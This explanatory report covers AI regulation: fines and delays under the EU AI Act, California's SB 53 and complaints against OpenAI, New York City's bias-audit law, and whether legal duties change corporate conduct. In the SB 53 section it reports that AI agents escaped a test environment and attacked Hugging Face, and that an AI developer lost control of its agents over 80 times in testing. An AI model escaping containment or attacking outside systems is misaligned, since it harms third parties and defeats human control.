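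The maximum fine is 35 million euros or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover for a banned practice, 15 million euros or 3 percent for breaking most other duties, and 7.5 million euros or 1 percent for misleading the authorities. The maximum is whichever figure is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small ones. The 2026 amendments extended the lower maximum to somewhat larger firms for the last two kinds of breach.

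The list of duties that carry the 15 million euro fine omits the right to an explanation and the rights assessment that banks must carry out. Penalties for violating either depend on national law, so a bank could face a larger fine for failing to keep its logs than for refusing to explain a decision to the applicant.

### Which duties apply in December 2026

The amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to start. The dates below come from the regulation and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

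| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Eight bans, including one on social scoring | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Transparency duties in Article 50 | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market before August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
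| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2028, postponed from 2 August 2027 |

The National Law Review notes that the rules for some uses, including credit assessment, have been postponed to December 2027. The bank therefore does not yet have to meet the duties on documentation, logging and human oversight.

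The EU's official reasons for the delay were that standards were late and member states were slow to set up national authorities. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the Commission asked for standards in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026. Enforcement can begin in practice only once member states have set up the authorities, according to Data Protection Report (2026).

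Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar who thinks the Act overregulates high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she argues that the EU has only given itself more time. The delay is still defensible, since fining a developer for failing a requirement that nobody had specified would be unfair. But it also means that legislators, like the people who wrote voluntary guidelines, found that it takes years to turn a principle into something an inspector can check.

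The amended Act also contains an exemption that may matter more than the delay. The high-risk rules cover a system in use before the new date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that launches its model in November 2027 and leaves the design alone may never have to meet them. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, but private lenders have no such deadline. The bank therefore has a reason to keep its old model, even if nobody can explain its decisions.

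The start date of the right to an explanation in Article 86 is less clear. The postponement does not mention that article, so the right arguably took effect in August 2026. However, the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that defines them is among the postponed provisions.

For now, the applicant gets more help from older or narrower laws. She has rights under the GDPR, and a 2023 consumer credit directive also entitles her to an explanation and a human review when a lender assesses her automatically. Member states had to apply the directive from 20 November 2026. If the lender refused her because of information in a database, it must tell her which database. That would lead her to the credit bureau, where she could find out about the phone bill.

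### California's SB 53: penalties for breaking one's own rules

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires frontier developers, the companies that train the most computationally demanding models, to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks if their annual revenue is above 500 million dollars. Each developer decides what to put in its framework and is then legally required to follow it. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a developer that breaks its framework can be penalized up to one million dollars per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue.

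Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model, and large developers must regularly send the state an assessment of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, according to the law firm O'Melveny. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, as the National Law Review explains. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed this requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

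In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi (2026) and a dozen other contributors defend this approach as a way to gather evidence. Companies know most about their own models, so the state lets them design the safeguards, makes them disclose what they did and checks their claims. The law also solves part of the problem with vague principles, because a company's own framework can contain commitments specific enough for a violation to be clear. But a company can lower its risk of a violation by committing to less, and it can weaken its existing framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

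In February 2026, the watchdog group Midas Project made the first public allegation, claiming that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for a model with high cyber risk. OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and conceded that its wording was "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026). A company that writes its own rules can therefore benefit from writing them ambiguously, unless the Attorney General takes it to court.

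By September the group was alleging at least three violations. In its framework, published in May, OpenAI promised to place each new model in a risk tier for four dangers, including loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company then released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied and pointed to evaluations under its older Preparedness Framework, which the Midas Project says does not assess loss of control. This allegation is stronger than the February one because anyone can check whether a document contains a tier. However, OpenAI may not have promised to publish the tiers, and it could have assigned them internally.

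In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California's SB 53 did not cover the incident (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law counts a loss of control as reportable only if it causes death or injury, which is probably much of the reason the attack was not covered. OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state in August to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

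California sued OpenAI in November. The title page of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that the state also accuses the company of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts and redacted messages. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

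Four days earlier, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits had sued five AI developers, including OpenAI. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) also relies on the unfair competition law. The groups could not have sued under SB 53's penalty clause, which only the Attorney General can enforce.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

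In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order with the same aim. It set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and put some broadband funding at risk for states whose laws the administration considers too burdensome.

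An executive order cannot repeal a state law; only Congress or a court can override one. According to Ziosi, California was still implementing SB 53 in November 2026, and the law had by then inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. The threat of an override may still weaken these laws, because companies have less reason to spend money on meeting a duty they expect to disappear.

### New York City's test of mandatory audits

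New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, is the best-studied legal duty of this kind. Employers that use certain automated tools to choose candidates for jobs or promotion must commission an independent bias audit every year, post a summary online and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. The fine is up to $500 for the first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones. Each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

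The auditor's main task is to calculate impact ratios. Suppose a tool selects 40 percent of the men who apply and 28 percent of the women. The ratio for women is 28/40, or 0.7. Under a long-standing federal guideline, a ratio below 0.8 can be evidence of discrimination. Local Law 144 requires the employer to publish the ratio but does not require it to stop using the tool.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, much as a job applicant would. They found audit reports from 18 employers (just under 5 percent) and notices to candidates from 13.

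The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may have used no automated tool. Others may have used one that the law does not cover, since the city's rules apply only if the tool's output is the sole factor, outweighs every other factor or overrides other conclusions, including a human's. Employers decide for themselves whether their tool meets this test and do not have to publish their reasoning, so an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether an employer broke the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

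Employers also have a reason to interpret the rules in their own favor, because a published ratio of 0.7 could help a rejected candidate sue for discrimination. In a related 2024 study, Lara Groves, Jacob Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 people who worked with the audit system. They concluded that lobbying had narrowed the definition so far that most companies considered their tools exempt. Auditors also struggled to get data from employers and software suppliers.

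The city could investigate what outsiders cannot see, but it seldom did. In December 2025 the State Comptroller published an audit of enforcement by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. Operators at the city's helpline misdirected three quarters of the auditors' test calls. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

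The auditors could identify only potential problems because they faced some of the same uncertainty as the students. Still, the gap between one and 17 suggests that the department was missing problems it could have investigated. A fine of $1,500 a day would exceed half a million dollars in a year, enough to worry many employers, but only if they expect someone to check whether they comply.

### Does a legal duty change conduct?

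Law does not remove the weaknesses that critics find in principles. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent", but someone still has to decide what is sufficient. Companies under legal pressure may also concentrate on what is easiest to document. The bank could have complete logs, a signed rights assessment and full instructions, and still never check whether a debt belongs to the right person.

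The Act's data rules might not cover that error. Article 10 covers the data used to train and test a model. Article 26 requires the data a bank enters about an applicant to be relevant and sufficiently representative, but does not mention accuracy. The phone bill is relevant to credit risk, but it is someone else's. The GDPR does require personal data to be accurate, so it fits her problem better, although it is not specifically about AI.

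There is some evidence that legal duties can change conduct. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, partly because OpenAI had not properly told people how it used their data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, then restored it about four weeks later with a fuller privacy notice and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, both of which it could have offered before the order.

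Clearview AI built a facial recognition database from photographs it collected online, and carried on despite public criticism and demands from social media companies to stop. After civil liberties groups sued under an Illinois law on biometric data, Clearview agreed in 2022 not to sell access to the database to most private companies anywhere in the United States.

The California investigation has also produced information that OpenAI had not disclosed voluntarily. According to the state's complaint, OpenAI admitted to the California Attorney General's Office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state says it still lacks the details, so its power to demand answers has only partly worked.

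These cases are encouraging, but they are examples of successful pressure and do not show how often law succeeds. A comparison of similar companies with and without the same duty would be much better evidence, but none is available. Italy's regulator and the Illinois courts could threaten a company's access to a market or impose large damages, and somebody was prepared to bring a case. In New York City, the duty was narrower and the department rarely looked for breaches. This suggests that the power and willingness to enforce a duty matter more than its presence in a statute, although there are too few cases to separate these causes. The AI Act's fines are large enough to matter, but its main test for systems like the bank's cannot begin before December 2027.
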